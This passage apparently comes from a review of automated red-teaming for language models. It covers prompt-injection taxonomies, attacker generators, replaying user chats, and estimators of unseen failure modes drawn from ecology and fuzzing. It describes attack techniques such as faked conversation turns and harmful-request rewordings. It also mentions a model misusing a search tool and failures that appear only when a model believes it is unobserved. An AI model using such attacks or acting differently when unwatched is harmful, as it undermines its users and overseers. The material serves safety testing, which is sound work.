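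*SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection techniques, comes closer to recording what each kind of attacker finds. It introduces PIAtlas, which sorts attacks into six classes by how the attacker constructs the hidden instruction, and applies it to 8,663 recorded attacks. The usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes, according to the summary of the results in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). Obfuscation, social engineering and fake message formatting were far more common among attackers facing a live defence than in the curated collections. This shows that a fixed collection can miss what real attackers do, but it doesn't rule out that an automated attacker could learn the same techniques.

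In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), an AI evaluator found 97 of 133 known usability problems in one app and 87 of 113 in another, missing 36 and 26. Usability problems are usually visible to anyone who examines the screens, so an AI evaluator might find a very different share of a language model's hidden failures.

*Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 15 professional red teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. The interviews predate GPT-Red and cover opinions about the tools, not which failures the tools missed. The study also found that red teams seldom involve ordinary users, whose conversations can supply tests that neither experts nor models would write.

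### Tests from real conversations

OpenAI tested this source of prompts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers took recent conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. An automated audit then looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model counted the known kinds. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, after removing identifying information.

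The researchers' best example of a new failure is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a search tool as a calculator. They report that their audit would have found this before release. This is unusually good evidence that user conversations can expose a failure mode missing from a developer's list, although the researchers already knew about the failure when they ran the test.

Replaying user conversations also gave better forecasts than using difficult prompts, which were chosen because earlier models had failed on them. Among types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The replay method's largest error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.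 Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product.

Researchers outside the company can use older public conversations to predict how often a model will misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For three recent GPT-5 models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. The old conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, so a prompt can expose a failure that didn't exist when the prompt was written.

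The method's errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with tools and long tasks. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which rarely put a model in situations where those failures occur, so more draws of the same kind won't fix this gap in coverage. Developers can instead build tests from incidents in actual use, as OpenAI did after problems with a model that works on long tasks led it to pause internal deployment. OpenAI says that improving on those tests also made the model safer in production.

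Ordinary conversations are a slow way to find rare failures, which can take hundreds of thousands of draws to appear. Developers still need attack generators to find rare but severe failures, because the generators can concentrate on dangerous situations that ordinary users seldom create.

### Which differences between generators help

There is good experimental evidence that access to the target helps an attacker succeed. Wallace and colleagues gave one attacker model a fixed number of queries and compared independent attempts with attempts that built on earlier results. The attempts that built on earlier results succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of queries. Since the attacker was the same model in both cases, its training can't explain the difference. The experiment counted successes, so it doesn't show whether access also leads to more failure modes.

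Expert knowledge also helps, and testers can give a model some of it as instructions. Damianakis and Psounis had a model write an attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques listed in PIAtlas, then rework the ones that failed. Against a Qwen model, the successful attacks covered more than 90% of the 34 broader techniques, while no other attacker they tested exceeded 65%. The comparison favours their method, because the same list guided the attacks and measured their coverage. But they also cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker restricted to faking conversation turns in only 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

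Gemma-2B solved some of Brown and colleagues' programming problems and the Pythia models solved none, possibly because their pretraining differed. This result is similar to the opening example, except that it involves correct programs instead of failures. Two capable models trained on similar data may differ far less.

Base models give more varied answers than their post-trained versions. As accuracy rises, the overlap between different models' mistakes also seems to grow faster among instruction-tuned models than among base models. A base model might therefore be useful as a second generator, but the evidence is indirect because these studies didn't pair a base model with its post-trained version and count the failures each found.

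The evidence is weakest for just switching to another company's model. A tester who wants a second source of tests has better reason to try user conversations, a specialist's list of techniques or an attacker that can query the target. The tester could run a small trial of each and record which failures only one source finds, which would show where to focus the remaining testing. The overlap between the failures each source finds can also help estimate how many failures all of them missed.

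## How can testers tell whether the sampler or the list of failures is exhausted?

A search that returns only known failures may have found nearly all of them, or its generator may have stopped producing new kinds of samples. The number of times each failure mode has appeared gives some information about those not yet found. Ecologists studied this problem long before software testers did. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used counts of rarely seen species to study the unseen part of an animal population, and how later statisticians treated Shakespeare's known writings as a sample of his vocabulary.

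### The chance that the next draw is new

The Good–Turing estimator puts the chance that the next draw shows an unseen mode at

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of draws and *f*₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once, or singletons. If 5,000 draws contain five singletons, the estimate is 0.1%, so the tester should expect to need about 1,000 more draws to find a new mode.

This works because a draw adds a new mode to the other *n* − 1 draws only if none of them shows that mode, which makes the mode a singleton. The share of such draws is therefore *f*₁/*n*. The argument requires independent draws from an unchanging generator, but no assumption about how common or rare the modes are.

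In the earlier example of a target with ten failure modes, 1,000 draws contain 1.1 singletons on average. This gives an estimate of 0.11%, which matches the true chance that the next draw shows a new mode. After 10,000 draws, about 68% of runs contain no singletons, so their estimate is zero, although the four rarest modes are nearly always still missing. Zero is close to the true chance of 0.004%, but a product that gives a million answers a day would show those four modes about 40 times a day together.

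Estimates based on a handful of singletons also vary a lot from run to run, so *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the estimator. The general guarantees are far too loose to rule out a rare failure. After 1,000 draws, a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) still allows up to a 5% chance that the total probability of all unseen modes exceeds its average by 5.5 percentage points.

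### A lower bound on the number of modes

The Chao1 estimator also uses *f*₂, the number of modes seen exactly twice:

$$\hat S = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

In *n* samples, a mode with probability *p* has a chance $(1-p)^n$ of never being seen, $np(1-p)^{n-1}$ of being seen once, and about $\tfrac12 n^2p^2(1-p)^{n-2}$ of being seen twice. The square of the second expression is twice the product of the first and third. Summed over all modes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality therefore gives an expected number of unseen modes of at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the expected numbers of modes seen once and twice. The two are equal only if all modes are equally likely.

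*Apodex Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent had to estimate how many different documents a source contained. Its sample contained 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice, so the Chao1 estimate is 391 + 336²/102 ≈ 1,498. On an earlier attempt, the agent had estimated 100.

Failure modes are rarely equally likely, so the true number can be much higher than the estimate. In the ten-mode example, Chao1 gives 4.9 + 1.2 = 6.1 modes from the average counts after 1,000 draws. No formula can correct the underestimate in general, because an unseen probability of 0.1% could belong to one mode or to a thousand modes at one in a million each. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason Anne Chao proposed a lower bound instead of a single best estimate.

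### The overlap between two searches

Capture–recapture compares two searches. Suppose search A finds 30 failure modes and search B finds 24, including 18 that A also found. A found 75% of B's modes, so if it also found 75% of all the modes, there are 40 in total:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

Here *m* is the number of modes that both found. The two searches found 36 between them, which leaves about four.

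This assumes that the modes A missed are as easy for B to find as the ones A found. Suppose instead that a target has 100 modes, 40 easy and 60 hard, and that each search has a 90% chance of finding each easy mode and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each search then finds about 42 modes, and they share about 33. The estimated total is 53 and the searches have found 51 between them, so two modes seem to remain when 49 actually do. If neither generator could produce the hard modes at all, the estimate would be 40, and the tester would conclude that the list was complete.

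The estimate is too high when the two searches use different kinds of input. If the searches above shared only three modes, because one used user conversations and the other used jailbreaks, the formula would give 240. Low overlap is still evidence that each source finds failure modes the other misses.

### When the generator can't reach a failure or keeps changing

None of the three estimates covers a failure that the generator can't produce. If a target leaks private data only when users write in Welsh, and the generator writes only in English, the leak won't affect any of the counts, however often Welsh speakers encounter it.

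Training the attacker during the search causes a different problem, because the chance of finding a new mode changes as it trains. Suppose its first 2,000 attacks include 40 modes that appear once and never return, and then it settles on one framing and spends the next 8,000 attacks repeating other known modes. Good–Turing estimates the chance that the next attack shows a new mode as 40/10,000, or 0.4%, but that chance was about 2% early in training and is now practically zero. Capture–recapture would be worse here. If the late attacks show only five modes, all of them already seen in the early attacks, the formula implies that the early search found everything. A tester can avoid both mistakes by freezing the attacker and drawing a new sample for the estimate, although the result then applies only to that version of the attacker.

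A single test can also reveal several failures, for example when an AI agent makes several mistakes in one long run. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth test of a program is the first to reach a large section of code. The number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021, so Good–Turing gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3/100. On real programs, the median error of this method was about a fifth of Good–Turing's. Someone who stopped testing when the estimate fell below a threshold would waste about seven times as much time with Good–Turing as with this method.

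### What happened in software fuzzing

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs. In *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing*, Groce and Regehr describe a pattern they have seen many times. A fuzzer finds many bugs at first, then almost none, and then a different fuzzer finds many more in the same program. Some of the remaining bugs are too rare for the first fuzzer to find in a reasonable time, and others it can't find at all. For example, Csmith, which generates C programs to test compilers, can't find a bug in how a compiler handles string comparisons because the programs it generates never compare strings.

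Fuzzers usually track coverage in a different sense from the one used so far, namely how much of the program's code the tests have run. Groce and Regehr distinguish four situations:

| Code coverage | New bugs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Still appearing | Keep going |
| Flat | None | Improve the fuzzer or test another program |
| Flat | Still appearing | The coverage measure is too crude |
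| Still rising | None | The fuzzer is exploring code that rarely has interesting bugs |

Red teamers can use the table by replacing code coverage with prompt variety. The third row then describes a grid of attack types that still yields new failures after every cell is filled, and the last row describes a generator that keeps applying the same trick to new subjects.

Their own tests of a compiler for smart contracts show that a quiet period can be misleading. They found a few bugs in early February, then nothing new for a few days, until they added new ways of altering the test inputs. Over a long period after that, more than a billion compilations produced only a few more bugs. In May they gave the fuzzer a wider set of example files to start from, which exposed several new bugs, some in a component it had never reached before.

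Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs and simulated extra machines by speeding up the clock in the recorded runs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines. In their hypothetical example, a company finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines and five critical bugs on 2.5 million. Once it has fixed those, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find up to five more. The ten-mode example follows the same pattern.

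Fuzzing researchers have also tested these estimators. *STADS* (2018), which introduced them to the field, reports 95 program paths seen once and 42 seen twice after a day of fuzzing an image library. Chao1 estimated that the fuzzer had already found 97.7% of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of about 4,700, but a week-long run found 5,392. Liyanage and colleagues found that such "false peaks" are common. All seven estimators they compared on real programs predicted totals that the fuzzers later exceeded. In week-long runs on 32 programs, coverage levelled off in only one when they plotted time on a logarithmic scale, though the curves always seem to flatten on an ordinary scale.

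The estimates may be unreliable partly because many fuzzers learn from their results. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias, because the chance of finding a given error rises during the search. In one *STADS* example, coverage was 70.5% after ten minutes and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. One proposed remedy is to trust the estimates only once modes seen once no longer outnumber modes seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, have published a plan to test this on artificial programs whose reachable code is known exactly, but no results.

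### Forecasting a failure from a smaller test

A tester who already knows which failure to worry about can ask how likely it will be among far more prompts than the test included. Jones and colleagues forecast this from each query's probability *p* of producing the behaviour. They convert *p* to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, fit a straight line and extend it. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is about 1.7%.

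Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with the 86% reported earlier for one pair of sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

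Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many queries from a cheap generator or fewer from an expensive one. They made the better choice in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always picking the generator that won more often. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

All of this assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that the test includes the kinds of query that matter most. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the second assumption. They built a set of prompts in which 0.32% were unusually effective attacks, so a sample of 44 usually contained none and a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to the small sample described only the ordinary prompts. The method also failed on real user prompts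 marked as toxic, where it underestimated the highest probability of a reply starting with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. They propose fine-tuning the target to make its failures easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main tests.

Measuring a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers may take about a million samples if testers sample the target directly, according to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Angell and colleagues estimated each query's probability of failure with only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the target and correcting for the change. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the target to write a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Using 30% of a set of 7,725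 reworded harmful requests, they could then predict the highest risk among the rest fairly well.

One rewording of a request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700. The estimate can also become unreliable if the altered model used to make it rarely produces some of the failures that the target model does produce (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

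These forecasts can show a tester that a known failure will become a problem at scale, but they don't cover failure modes missing from the list.

### Planting failures and changing the generator

The most direct way to test a search is to plant known failures and count how many it finds. A tester could fine-tune a copy of the target to fail in 20 known ways, such as revealing a password whenever a prompt mentions a certain city, and then run the search without telling it what was planted. If it finds 12 of the 20, along with 30 natural failure modes, the tester can use the same arithmetic as capture–recapture to estimate that there are about 50 natural ones in total. Finding all 20 would give 95% confidence that the search catches at least 86% of failures *like the planted ones*. Natural failures may be harder to find, so the planted set should include some that need unusual prompts or long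 conversations.

Software testers have for years deliberately introduced faults to see whether their tests catch them, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using species estimators to work out how many of those faults a test generator could catch. Old bugs can serve the same purpose. Böhme and Falk used 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability, and two of the vulnerabilities were not found within 20 seconds, even with the equivalent of 1,024 machines. A red teamer could similarly hold back failures that users have reported and check whether the search rediscovers them.

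If a search misses most of the planted failures, the sampler is the problem, even when the discovery curve is flat. If it finds nearly all of them and no new natural ones, the list is probably close to complete for failures about as hard to find as the planted ones.

Changing the generator gives a less controlled but more realistic test. If 300 draws from a new source show nothing new, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of a new mode is below 1% per draw from that source. A single new mode proves that the list was incomplete. Finding none is weaker evidence that the list is complete when the new source is another language model, because models share many mistakes. Under a related rule described by Groce and Regehr, testers split a search into several parts and stop when every part has found the same bugs. If all the parts use one generator, agreement between them shows only that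 this generator has few new bugs left to find.

### Checking the labels and reporting the curve

Good–Turing and Chao1 both depend heavily on the number of singletons, or modes seen only once, and a singleton often depends on one judge's decision about one output. With four modes seen once and four seen twice, Chao1 estimates that two modes remain unseen. If the judge also mistakes four repeats of common modes for new ones, there are eight singletons and the estimate rises to eight. A second judge should therefore group the failures again without seeing the first judge's labels, and a person should read at least the singletons. If the two groupings give very different estimates, the estimates mostly reflect how the judges group failures.

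The number of groups also depends on how many failures the tester has collected, because a larger set tends to contain more kinds. Huang and colleagues found that models with higher error rates had more groups of failures (a correlation of 0.86). They concluded that such models fail in more diverse ways, which may be true, but more failures would tend to produce more groups anyway. To compare two targets fairly, a tester should count the groups in equal-sized random samples of failures from each.

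Reports should show the number of modes found against the number of draws, preferably on a logarithmic scale, next to the attack success rate. Two searches of 10,000 draws might both have a success rate of 12%, but one finds 14 modes, each many times, and the other finds 60 modes, of which 35 appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw reveals a new mode is about zero for the first search and 0.35% for the second, so only the second gives testers a clear reason to continue with the same generator. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and reports how fast a search finds distinct vulnerabilities, how many threat categories it covers, how new and severe the finds are, whether they can be reproduced, and how many an expert rejects.

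### Deciding when to stop

The length of the latest run without a discovery is a poor guide to when to stop, though testers often rely on it. In *STADS*, estimates based on that length could change by more than four orders of magnitude within seconds, while Good–Turing estimates stayed fairly steady. It is better to set a threshold before the search begins. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than ten new branches of code in 15 minutes. A red teamer could stop using a generator when the estimated chance of a new mode falls below one in 10,000, and spend the rest of the budget on a different generator.

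The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses Good–Turing to estimate the remaining risk when a search has found no failures. Testers sort all outputs, including the harmless ones, into kinds of behaviour. If 30 kinds appear exactly once in 10,000 outputs, the chance that the next output shows a new kind is about 0.3%. If the sorting would separate a failure from harmless behaviour, a first failure would be a new kind, so the chance that the next output is a failure should be no higher than 0.3%.

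Testers can use some of the remaining budget on prompts that have looked safe so far. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ranks these prompts by their content and the results of a few initial samples, then draws more samples from the highest-ranked ones. But testers will not find a failure that appears only when a model believes it is not being tested, however many samples they draw.
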